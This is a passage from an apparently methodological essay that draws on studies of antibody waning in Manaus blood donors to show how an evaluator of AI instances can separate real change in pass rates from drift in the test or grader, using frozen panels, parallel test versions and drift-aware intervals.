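| Fixed error rates | 25.8% | about 84% |
| Kadelka and colleagues | 47.6% | about 45% |
| Buss and colleagues | 76.0% | about 28% |

Kadelka and colleagues suspect that June's donors included too many people who had been infected. If so, the earlier model would have needed very fast fading to fit the later fall. Their own estimates dropped when they left out the June survey but barely changed when they left out May or July. They also cite a separate study of Manaus residents that put the share at 42% to 45% six months into the epidemic.

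The original team had meanwhile improved its method. In *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, Prete, Buss and colleagues (2022) followed 7,675 repeat blood donors. These donors typically went from positive to negative in 203 days, compared with 280 days for the recovered patients who donated plasma, most of whom had been sicker. The team's model multiplies the test's initial sensitivity by the chance that an infected person still tests positive after a given number of weeks, then sums over everyone infected so far. For December 2020, the raw share was 34.6%. Correcting it with fixed error rates gave 36.1%, and correcting it for fading antibodies gave 75.0%.

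This weakens the lower estimate, because Kadelka and colleagues measured fading in recovered patients with symptoms. When they used a group closer in severity to the blood donors, the October estimate rose only slightly. Wei, Musa and colleagues (2022) reach different figures in *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2*, where they explain the two waves with infection rates of 30% and 40%. The dispute remains open because nobody measured the test's sensitivity in October on a representative group of people known to have had the virus.

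The researchers in Manaus could tell that the fixed correction was wrong because they knew the true share couldn't fall. An evaluator of AI instances can't make that check, because instances can lose skills and owners can retire them. If a test's sensitivity fell by half, the corrected share would also fall, and the evaluator could easily mistake this for a real decline.

### A fixed panel of known instances

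The evaluator can test the same panel of known positives and known negatives in every round. The panel has to stay frozen, so the evaluator stores a copy of each instance's weights, memory and tools and restores it after each test so that the instance can't remember the tasks. If the panel's results change by more than chance would explain, the test must have changed.

Comparing each instance with itself also takes far fewer instances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop in specificity, an evaluator would need about 8,000 known negatives per round if each round used different instances. A fixed panel would need about 800 if the drop were the only thing changing verdicts. Random changes in verdicts from one run to the next raise that number.

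Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used the same idea to find out whether a score fell because the product got worse or because the grader changed. The grader regularly re-scored a fixed set of items that people had already labelled. The items and labels stayed the same, so any shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels had to come from the grader. When Li switched the grader from one Gemini model to another without notice, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the product's scores. The method attributed that change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on one data set and all 240 on another.

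Frequent checks for changes in the grader cause false alarms. Li tested the common industry practice of applying an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new result arrives, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has changed, with a stake that starts at 1 and grows or shrinks with each re-scored item. If nothing has changed, the bets do not gain on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator looks.

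However, a frozen panel detects changes in the test but not changes in the fleet, such as instances that remember leaked tasks or have improved to just below the threshold. Specificity measured on the panel would stay at 95% while specificity on the fleet fell. The evaluator therefore also needs some known negatives from the current fleet in each round, and some new tasks as difficult as the old ones. If the fleet does much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

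The choice of panel also matters. The specially chosen proposals exaggerated Gemma's shift, and the recovered patients in Brazil kept their antibodies longer than ordinary donors did. A panel, like any validation set, should include both instances close to the threshold and typical members of the fleet.

### Running the old and new versions together

When the test has to change, the evaluator can run both versions on the same instances for one round. The old version gives the change since the previous round, and the new one starts a new series. Buss and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 1,000 blood donations from São Paulo, using a second test whose results fade more slowly. The original test found 103 positives and the second found 30 more. If all 133 were real, the original test's sensitivity was 77.4%. That is probably too high if both tests missed some of the same infections.

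Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 of a new grader's scores on a stratified set of known examples and looking for three problems in order. If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator should not use it. If its ranking of the examples differs from the old grader's by more than the old grader's random variation, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, and the new grader must re-score the old material. If it is only consistently more lenient or strict, a simple recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs for these decisions after seeing some of their data, and have since checked them on only two more pairs of graders. An evaluator who keeps the transcripts from every round can re-score them with little extra work. But old transcripts don't reveal what the instances could have done with better prompts or tools, so if the elicitation changes,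 the evaluator must test instances again.

### An interval that allows for drift

Suppose the evaluator surveys 5,000 instances in each round of the running example and the raw share rises from 6.5% to 8.0%. Assuming the error rates stay constant, the corrected share rises by 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.4.

The evaluator also tests a panel of 800 known negatives and 100 known positives in both rounds. Eight negatives change from fail to pass and eight from pass to fail, and five positives change in each direction, so the panel's error rates are the same in both rounds. But with 16 changed verdicts among the 800 negatives, the estimated change in specificity has a standard error of 0.5 points. Including this and the smaller effect of uncertainty about sensitivity widens the interval for the growth to between 0.1 and 3.9 points.

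If the panel had instead shown that specificity fell to 94%, the evaluator would use the new rate for the second round. They would then correct the 8.0% to 2.7%, and the estimated growth would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 2.0.

The interval still assumes that the error rates changed by the same amount in the fleet as in the panel. If the fleet's specificity may have fallen by up to one point more than the panel's, the lower end of the interval drops by about 1.3 points, from 0.1 to −1.2, and the evaluator can no longer conclude that the share grew. Ruling out that extra fall in specificity would require a larger sample of known negatives from the current fleet.
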